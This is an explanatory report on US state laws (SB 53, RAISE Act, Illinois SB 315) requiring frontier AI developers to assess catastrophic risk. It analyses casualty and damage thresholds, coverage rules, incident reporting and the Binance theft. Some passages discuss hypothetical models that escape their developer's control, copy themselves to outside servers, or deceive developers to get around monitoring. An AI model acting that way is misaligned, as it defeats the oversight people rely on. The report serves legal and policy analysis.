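# Mandatory periodic risk assessment of AI systems and the casualty and damage thresholds that define catastrophic harm

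## What the assessments are and which developers must make them

A catastrophic risk assessment is a developer's study of whether its AI models could contribute to a disaster, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack with many victims. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the largest developers to assess this risk and report their findings. California's law came first, and the other two follow it closely.

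California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce it. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of its internal use of its models, including unreleased ones. The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts harm as catastrophic when a single incident of a listed kind kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

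Suppose a San Francisco company had $900 million in revenue last year. It uses 8 × 10^25 computing operations on the first training run of a new general-purpose model, then another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Neither stage alone reaches the legal threshold of 10^26 operations, but the law counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The company therefore has to publish, by the day of release, a summary of what it found about, for example, the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If its engineers have been using the model in-house for months, the company's quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services must include any assessment it made of that use.

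Developers carry out the assessments themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains this choice as a way for lawmakers to balance the risk of entrenching ineffective policies by writing rules too early against the risk of leaving the public exposed by writing them too late. Because AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them choose the methods but requires them to disclose evidence, which government bodies can check and future lawmakers can use.

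Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and the certainty of an accident that kills one person both amount to one expected death, but only the larger accident would exceed California's casualty threshold. The act sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability, which it describes only as "foreseeable and material". Developers therefore cannot tell from the statute how unlikely a catastrophe must be before they may disregard it.

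### Three kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for three things in this field and often confuse them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. This describes a coverage threshold, which determines whether a law applies to a developer. SB 53 also uses capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and a harm threshold, which concerns the size of a disaster.

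| Threshold | Quantity | Who sets it under SB 53 | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training compute and company revenue | The legislature | The law's duties apply to the developer |
| Capability | A model's abilities, as shown by tests | The developer, in its framework | The developer must apply the safeguards in its framework |
| Harm | Deaths and serious injuries, or property damage | The legislature | The harm is large enough to count as catastrophic |

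The imaginary company crossed the coverage threshold by using a lot of computing power, which does not show that its model is dangerous. To find out whether it is, the company tests the model against its own capability thresholds. Its framework might, for example, require extra safeguards before release for any model that can guide a novice through most of the steps to a biological weapon. The harm threshold describes an event in the world, and an assessment normally deals with events that have not happened.

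California's AI law places requirements on companies before any disaster occurs. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The law's $1 billion threshold defines which disasters the company is to look for.

### Coverage by compute and revenue

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 53 applies this threshold to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A developer of a foundation model above the threshold is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation can therefore qualify even if its own revenue is low.

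A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. One with revenue below $500 million still has to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must produce the framework and the risk assessments. Shortly after the law passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that most of the requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds. At that time, outside analysts placed only a few models above 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and Carnegie expected other major laboratories to exceed that level soon.

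Why choose these two quantities, when neither measures danger? Bommasani and colleagues compare four families of coverage threshold:

- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees
- the cost of building the model, in money or in computing power
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities
- the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users

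Their default advice is to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule, so a rule against misuse of dangerous abilities would be based on tests for those abilities. They also give three practical criteria, which weigh against this approach.

Determination time is the point at which anyone can know the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, because it has to budget for it. Test results are available only once the model exists, and the number of users only after release. This limits what a law can require, because a company that learns after release that a law covers it can no longer follow that law's rules for handling training data. The second criterion is measurability. Fairly authoritative methods exist for counting compute, but experts still disagree about which tests of dangerous abilities to trust. The last criterion is external verifiability,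 which is whether outsiders can check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York to show that a rule may fail through widespread "null compliance" when companies alone decide whether it covers them. Those who run or monitor data centres may be able to verify compute. Revenue also does well by these criteria, because a company knows last year's figure and auditors can check it.

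Training compute is a convenient measure, but it is only weakly linked to risk. It doesn't reflect how widely a developer distributes a model or what people do with it. It also excludes inference compute, the computing a model uses while it answers, which developers increasingly add to improve results. And the same amount of training compute produces more capable models each year. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which generally supports SB 53, puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. If that pace held for four years, efficiency would double three times, and a developer could match today's 10^26 performance with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss capable new models while still covering old, inefficient ones.

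Distillation creates another gap. A developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers and so obtains much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing model. It does not mention the compute used for a separate model whose answers served as training data. Bommasani and colleagues list distillation and synthetic training data among the practices that make compute hard to account for.

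The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that compute thresholds miss. According to Carnegie, its 2025 models fell below 10^26 operations, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than similar American models. This finding shows that a model below the threshold can still be easy to misuse, but not that the models could help cause a catastrophe.

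Bommasani and colleagues also use DeepSeek to warn against generic thresholds based on developer size. Small organisations can build influential and risky models, and a size test may cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids covering those large companies because it applies only to developers that have both high revenue and a frontier model, so a supermarket chain with billions in revenue is exempt if it has trained no frontier model. But requiring both conditions makes the problem of small developers worse, since a developer that falls below either threshold has no assessment duties, however capable its model is. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, where it said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier but conceded that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further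 legislation.

Coverage can also depend on research spending instead of revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would tie coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A young laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could meet that requirement while remaining below California's revenue threshold.

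The European Union keeps a compute threshold but allows exceptions to it. Its AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold, but the regulator may also consider test results, the size of the training data or the number of business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that these measures miss. This is close to the conclusion of Bommasani and colleagues, who would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for developers that may deserve a closer look. The European approach covers more models, but developers have less certainty in advance about whether the law will apply to them.

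California has no comparable power to designate a model. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered, but the legislature removed that power. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are nearly the same as those in the California Report. Only the legislature can change the numbers in these definitions. The mandatory review does not cover the harm threshold. Ziosi and colleagues still count which companies to cover among the main decisions California faces in implementing the law.

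### How the state laws came about

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which set its coverage threshold at $100 million in training costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and that month requested the study that became the California Report, published in June 2025.

SB 53 was already before the legislature by then. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), its sponsors narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

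New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the original compute test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Two differences in coverage remain. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, and it limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no express geographic limit and may reach developers outside California.

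Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026. Its coverage thresholds are materially identical to those of the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A developer already subject to California's or New York's law will therefore almost certainly be subject to Illinois's too, if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish a framework and a new duty to undergo yearly outside audits begin only on January 1, 2028. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

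No federal statute requires these assessments as of December 2026. The outgoing Congress declined to restrict AI. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for new bills from January 2027, but President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, could veto them. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, provides only for a voluntary review of new models before release. Basic questions about how the review would work were still open in August, according to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

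## How the casualty and damage thresholds are worded

California's legislature wrote the definition of catastrophic risk for SB 53, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat it almost word for word. The definition covers how the harm happens as well as how large it is. For example, an explosion at a chemical plant that kills 200 people falls outside it unless a frontier model did one of three listed things and the developer's handling of that model materially contributed to the deaths.

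A catastrophic risk has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model.
- The developer's activity would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm exceeds one of two figures: 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage or loss.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
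- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines twelve terms, according to AGORA's copy of the act, but only four help interpret this list: "frontier developer", "frontier model", "deploy" and "property". The act does not define "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "single incident", "expert-level", "meaningful", "cyberattack" or "evading the control", so developers have to interpret these terms themselves when they decide what to assess.

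### The developer's part in the harm

A risk is foreseeable if someone could anticipate it before the harm occurs, but the act leaves open whose foresight counts. Suppose a developer never tests its model's knowledge of virology, and the model later helps someone make a pathogen. If only what the developer knew counts, it benefits from having skipped the test. Skipping the test is no excuse under the usual standard in American negligence law, which is what a careful developer would have known. "Material" presumably rules out remote or trivial risks.

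The definition covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model, so a developer cannot consider only its released products. Development includes harm during training or testing. Storage matters because thieves might copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Use includes the company's own work with an unreleased model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A customer's misuse of a model is connected to the developer because the developer deployed it.

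The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a lower bar than causing it. A terrorist's decision to release a pathogen therefore does not automatically absolve the company whose model helped to make it. It is less clear how large the contribution must be. When the New York State Legislature first took up the RAISE Act, the bill included a test for harm inflicted by a human. The developer's activities counted only if they had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict the harm. The definition that New York later took from California has no such test.

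The choice of causation test can decide a case. If two rival models would each have given a terrorist the same crucial instructions and he used one of them, the attack would have happened even without that model. Under a test that asks only whether it would have, the developer could argue that the model contributed nothing material. That argument would fail if the court asked whether the model played a substantial part in the attack as it actually happened. New York's amended law expressly does not prevent a large developer from asserting that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm, but it does not specify how a court should weigh that argument.

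### Counting casualties and damage

Because the law requires "more than" 50 people, the smallest qualifying number is 51. The most natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries count together, so a gas release that killed 20 people and seriously injured 35 would qualify with 55 casualties. But the casualty and damage thresholds are alternatives that cannot be combined, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million in property would meet neither.

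It is unclear which injuries count as serious. SB 53 uses "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk, "bodily injury" in parts of the definition of a critical safety incident, and "serious physical injury" in the rule on urgent reports. Since the legislature included "physical" in only one of these terms, a lawyer could argue that severe psychological injury counts towards the 50-person threshold. An opponent could reply that "injury" ordinarily means bodily harm when it appears next to "death". The two interpretations could produce very different counts after an attack that killed few people but traumatised many.

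Property may be tangible or intangible, so the $1 billion can include data or cryptocurrency as well as buildings. All three laws exclude losses in the value of equity, meaning shares in a company. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million worth of a company's equipment and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. Without this exclusion, bad news about a large listed company could cause stock market losses that exceeded the threshold on their own.

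SB 53 does not specify how to value property. An assessor could use the repair cost, the replacement cost or the market price, and these may differ widely for old equipment or rare data. The law also does not set a valuation date, which matters for assets whose price changes by the hour, or specify whether to subtract property that the owner later recovers. The $1 billion figure is not adjusted for inflation. After ten years of 3% annual inflation, $1 billion would buy only what about $744 million buys today, so the threshold would gradually cover smaller disasters.

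The phrase "a single incident" limits how much harm an assessor may add up. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, steals $20 million from each of 60 banks over three months. If the thefts form one incident, the $1.2 billion total exceeds the threshold, but if each theft is a separate incident, each falls far below it. A shared plan, a shared software flaw and a continuous run by one agent would all be reasons to treat the thefts as one incident. Different victims and long gaps between the thefts would be reasons to treat them as separate. The New York bill as introduced had no single-incident condition, so it was easier to read as covering the combined harm of a campaign.

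### Three routes to a catastrophe

A large enough harm counts only if the model contributed to it through one of the three listed routes. These routes differ greatly in how independently the model must act.

The weapons route applies even if a human plans the attack and makes every decision, as long as the model provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing the weapon. "Expert-level" could mean help as good as a specialist would give, or help that even a specialist would find useful. A model that guides a novice through standard laboratory methods might meet only the first definition. A developer that tests its model only with trained virologists could therefore miss a risk that the law covers.

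The legislature's definition covers cyberattacks and crimes only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense. Since a model cannot be guilty of a crime, the test is whether its conduct would be one if a human had committed it. Murder and theft both depend on the offender's state of mind, so a court would have to decide whether to look for something like intent in the model's behaviour or assume the intent that a human would normally have had.

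If a criminal tells an agent to rob an exchange, and it finds a weakness, breaks in and moves the money while he sleeps, it has probably acted without meaningful supervision, but not if he approves every command. Most real attacks are likely to fall between these cases, with a person choosing the target and checking progress every hour or so. Whether that is enough supervision depends on the word "meaningful", which is undefined.

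The wording also leaves unclear whose supervision matters. Under a literal reading, any human's supervision counts, even a thief's, so the more closely a thief supervises an agent, the less likely the theft is to qualify by this route. The phrase could instead mean supervision by people with a right to control the model, such as its developer or an authorised user. The act gives some support to this broader reading. Courts must construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of "malicious uses and malfunctions". Hackers who use AI maliciously usually direct it. However, the drafters could easily have written "authorised" before "human" and did not.

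New York's earlier wording was broader on this point. The bill as introduced required only that the model act "with limited human intervention", and it covered any crime under the state's penal law that involved intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A fraudster who occasionally checked on his AI agent would have found it harder to argue that its conduct fell outside that definition.

The evasion route does not require a crime, so a model that copied itself to an outside server and then accidentally disrupted a power grid could qualify if the harm were large enough. The phrase "developer or user" suggests that escaping either one's control is enough, so a model might qualify by ignoring its user even if its developer could still switch it off. Models often depart from instructions in small ways, and the act does not specify when disobedience becomes evasion. It is also unclear whether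 a model evades control if it obeys an outsider who has taken it over.

### What the definition excludes

The definition does not cover risks from information that a model outputs if the public can get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a paragraph from a chemistry textbook adds little to what a library offers. The developer may point to the textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot that would give the same answer. The exclusion applies only to information, so it does not cover an agent that breaks into a computer using a published technique.

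It is unclear how close a match "substantially similar" requires. A model might gather facts from 40 public papers, correct their errors and arrange them into a working procedure that was not itself public. On a strict reading of "form", the exclusion would not apply to that procedure. This reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, since finding and combining the facts may be the hardest part of the work.

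The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that destroyed $2 billion in property, the developer would not have to treat that risk as catastrophic. The definition still covers unlawful federal activity and the actions of state and foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. This probably changes little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. But it makes clear that a model's presence in a large computer system is not enough for harm to count, which matters because companies often connect models to databases, browsers and programs that carry out commands.

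SB 53 defines catastrophic risk a second time in its protections for employees who report dangers. The numbers and routes are the same, but this definition refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. The law can therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from a smaller model, trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, that the company has no duty to assess under the main definition. This protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

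Clearer definitions are more likely to come from New York than from a California agency. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, while California's law grants no similar authority. California's courts could settle what the terms mean, but only when someone brings a case. The Attorney General can sue over breaches of a developer's duties, and an employee's retaliation suit might also require a court to decide what counts as a catastrophic risk.

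### Statutory and company figures compared

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a damage threshold of $500 million but referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The RAISE Act as first signed set its thresholds at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the amendment replaced them with those in California's enacted law. The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315, the version one chamber sent to the other, used the same figures as California's law.

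Companies had their own definitions before any of the three states passed a law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

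| Law or policy | Term | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | Critical harm | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
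| Illinois SB 315, engrossed text | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

New York's amendment roughly halved the casualty threshold, so a disaster with 60 deaths can now qualify where it could not before. But the new text requires a single incident, which may make a series of smaller harms harder to count. Cooley notes that the amendment also revised the description of what the model must do.

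The gap between the companies' figures and the states' is much larger. An attack that killed 400 people and destroyed $20 billion in property would reach eight times California's casualty figure and 20 times its damage figure but fall below both of OpenAI's. The damage figures also measure different things, since economic damage can include costs other than property damage, such as lost production. Both company documents predate SB 53, which now requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A company may keep a higher figure for its own decisions, but a framework that dealt only with harms above that figure would omit disasters that the law covers.

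### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, an exchange where customers trade and store digital assets. The FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to Greig (2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied it. California's definition was in force at the time, and the attackers had used one of Binance's own AI tools. Only a court could rule on whether such an event meets the definition, but press accounts of Binance's initial report allow a provisional analysis.

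The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold the keys to its cryptocurrency, tried to install an AI coding tool and clicked on a malicious advertisement. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, he downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent him a coding test that contained malware.

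On October 20, the attackers used the AI tool from the second engineer's computer to help gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from the wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes and then took bitcoin and other currencies.

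The damage condition is the easiest to apply. Cryptocurrency is intangible property, and the amount was more than six times the threshold. About $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, but even if a court subtracted all of that, $3.45 billion would remain. Binance's promise to cover its customers' losses shifts the loss to Binance but doesn't reduce it.

The theft was probably also a single incident. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the attackers prepared for five months and were still removing money nearly four hours after the first transfer. They moved several currencies out of several wallets, but in one continuous operation against one company, so treating each currency as a separate incident would be artificial.

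It is unclear whether a frontier model was involved. Constantin mentions only an internal AI tool and does not identify the model behind it, its developer or the computing power used to train it. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* refers to Binance's "own artificial intelligence models", which could mean models that Binance trained or models that it obtained elsewhere and used in its products. If the model was trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, the definition does not apply, whatever the tool did. If Binance had access to a larger model from a frontier developer, that developer's deployment would provide the necessary link.

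The theft clearly did not involve the weapons route. Under the route for unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, the October 20 intrusion and the October 29 theft must be considered separately. According to press accounts, the attackers carried out the theft by running a script with stolen credentials, and there is no description of the AI tool moving any money. Breaking into the developers' systems could count as a cyberattack, and the tool had some part in it. But the attackers used the tool, which suggests that they were directing it. On the literal reading, their direction would count as human supervision, so this route would not apply. It might apply if only authorised supervision counts and nobody at Binance was overseeing the tool, or if the attackers gave the tool a goal and left it to find its own way into the two systems. Neither point is clear from the press accounts.

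The evasion route fits less well. Binance lost control of its tool in the ordinary sense, since intruders were using it for their own ends, but "evading" suggests that the model itself escaped control. If the attackers only opened the tool from an employee's computer and typed instructions, the model may have behaved as it would have for that employee. A stronger case would require evidence that the model bypassed restrictions Binance had placed on it.

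*Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026) reports Binance's account that attackers used both a fake job interview and an internal AI tool to steal the money. The tool evidently helped them reach the wallets, but whether it contributed materially may depend on whose computer it helped them access. AsiaOne adds that the thieves drained the funds from a third engineer's computer. If that engineer was one of the two wallet developers, the tool may have helped them get into the computer they needed.

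Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that, apart from the step on October 20, the attackers used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad permission to deploy software. He said "none of it required a model". This supports the view that the attack succeeded mainly through human deception and poor access controls. But Segal excluded the October 20 step, so his comments do not show that the attackers could have completed it without the tool.

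The answer depends on what the tool did. The case for a material contribution would be strong if it analysed Binance's systems and found a route that the attackers had missed. But it may have served only as a program with access to many computers, a job that ordinary remote-management software could have done. The exclusion for harm in combination with other software would then support the developer. The exclusion for public information would matter only if the tool's contribution was information, and the one for federal activity is irrelevant to a theft blamed on North Korea.

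The foreseeability condition depends on what the developer could reasonably have expected before the attack. A developer might reasonably expect criminals to misuse an AI tool inside a company, but not expect this particular sequence of events. The condition would be easier to meet if foreseeing the general kind of harm were enough. The developer would also need to know, or be able to find out, that customers were connecting its model to sensitive systems.

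On the public evidence, the theft easily exceeds the damage threshold but may not meet the definition. Records of the tool's activity could show which model it used, what instructions the attackers gave it and whether it gave them access they could not have gained themselves. The public may never learn whether an AI developer reported the theft to California. SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services' annual summaries, which begin in January 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

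## Which duties depend on the thresholds, and on what schedule

Whether the Binance theft met California's definition matters mainly for incident reporting, the only duty in SB 53 that begins after something has gone wrong. Elsewhere, lawmakers and companies have used the same or similar thresholds for different purposes. New York initially used them to forbid some releases, Anthropic has proposed using them to limit the government's power to block a model, and an Illinois bill would use them to protect developers from lawsuits. Raising a threshold weakens a duty to report but also narrows a protection from lawsuits, so whether a higher threshold is stricter on developers depends on the rule that uses it.

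### Deciding what developers must disclose

The harm threshold in SB 53 mostly determines which dangers developers must cover in the framework, the report on each new model and the internal-use summary, because all three deal with catastrophic risk.

Suppose tests show that a new model could help a novice poison a family of five and help a trained chemist make a nerve agent capable of killing hundreds. The nerve agent risk belongs in the release report, but the company may leave out the poisoning risk because five deaths fall below the threshold, even if it thinks a poisoning attempt is far more likely.

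The duty to assess is indirect. According to AGORA's copy of the act, a large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten matters, including the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and must then comply with that description. The testing a developer has to do therefore depends on what its framework promises, such as tests after every major upgrade. The internal-use summary covers "any assessment" of that risk, so a developer that made no assessment during a quarter would have nothing to summarise, although it might be in breach of its framework.

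The threshold also limits the ban on materially false or misleading statements, because the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. One objection is that the ban encourages companies to stay silent, since a company that never discusses a danger cannot misstate it. The reporting duties partly address this, because a large developer has to publish something about catastrophic risk with each new model. Those duties do not apply to interviews and blog posts, where a cautious company can still say nothing.

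### Incidents that developers must report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the harm threshold affects only two of them.

| Incident | Harm that must have occurred | Role of the harm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | A death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from that risk | Determines which risks count |
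| The developer loses control of a model | A death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None | The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

In some cases, a single injury is therefore enough to require a report, such as when a model escapes its developer's control and its actions break a worker's arm. If the model instead causes $900 million in damage but injures nobody, the loss-of-control rule does not apply, and the damage is too small to qualify as a catastrophe. Theft of a model's weights is also outside the list until it results in an injury, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Press accounts of the Binance theft mention no injuries, so a developer whose model was involved would probably have had to report it only if it met the full definition of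 catastrophic risk.

The rule on materialised risks is ambiguous about attacks that partly fail. Suppose a model helps a group release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but doctors contain it after ten deaths. On a strict reading, the risk was of more than 50 casualties, so it did not materialise. On a looser reading, it materialised when the group released the pathogen, and the ten deaths are harm resulting from it. The looser reading better fits the purpose of incident reports, since officials can learn a lot from a near miss.

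Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm. The threshold here applies to harm that could happen, as it does in the framework. A model that disguises a small coding error would qualify only if its behaviour showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

### Forbidding a release

According to Cooley, New York's original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of harm at the act's threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The March 2026 amendment removed that prohibition, leaving New York with disclosure and reporting duties like California's.

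A developer that finds a problem has different duties under the two approaches. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance that its new model will contribute to an attack that kills 200 people. Under a disclosure law, it must summarise the finding and its safeguards, and may then release the model. Under the original RAISE Act, it had to decide before release whether a 1% chance was unreasonable. The harm threshold didn't resolve this because it specified only the size of the harm, and the Act's only standard for probability was the word "unreasonable".

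Under the prohibition, a developer could not have published an alarming assessment result and released the model anyway, which California's law allows unless the developer's own framework rules it out. But the company would have had to judge the risk before release, using disputed tests, and a court might have reviewed that judgement after a disaster, when the danger looked obvious. Developers could have responded by improving safeguards, or by testing less to find fewer reasons not to release.

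### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would use the threshold to limit the government's power to block models. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

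Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Commerce would be the only department or agency that could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

The draft uses the same numbers as California, but California's definition doesn't require the risk to be imminent. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model creates a 5% chance each year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, or 500 expected deaths a year. A large developer in California would have to include the finding in its release report, but a judge applying the draft might refuse to block the model because nobody could point to a particular attack being prepared.

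Critics also objected to the court procedure. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a blocking order harder to get than under existing law. Hashim did find some of the draft's provisions, including those on company security and on AI that automates AI research, better than those of the rival FRONTIER Act.

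Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response at length. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, and accepted that too high a standard of proof could keep the government from ever using the power. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. He defended the harm threshold by saying it came directly from California law, but added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

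Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government take a model down first and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. The government had already done something similar without a dedicated procedure in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Mowshowitz prefers a formal mechanism because he thinks the episode damaged American alliances and trust in American technology.

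How much the draft would restrict the government depends partly on whether it would have prevented that order. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. TechSpot's account of the ban on action by other agencies suggests a wider restriction. If export controls remain available, the government can still act faster than it could through the court, and the harm threshold restricts it much less than critics fear.

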